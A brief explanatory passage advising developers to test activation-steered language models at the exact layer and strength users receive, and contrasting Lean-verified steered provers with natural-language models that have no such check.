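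A developer who offers a steered model should test it with the steering vector applied, at the layer and strength that users will get. If users can choose the layer and strength for each request, there are too many combinations to test, so it is safer to offer a few fixed settings. Lean checks every proof a steered prover writes, no matter which hidden states produced it, but a steered model that answers in ordinary language has no such safeguard.
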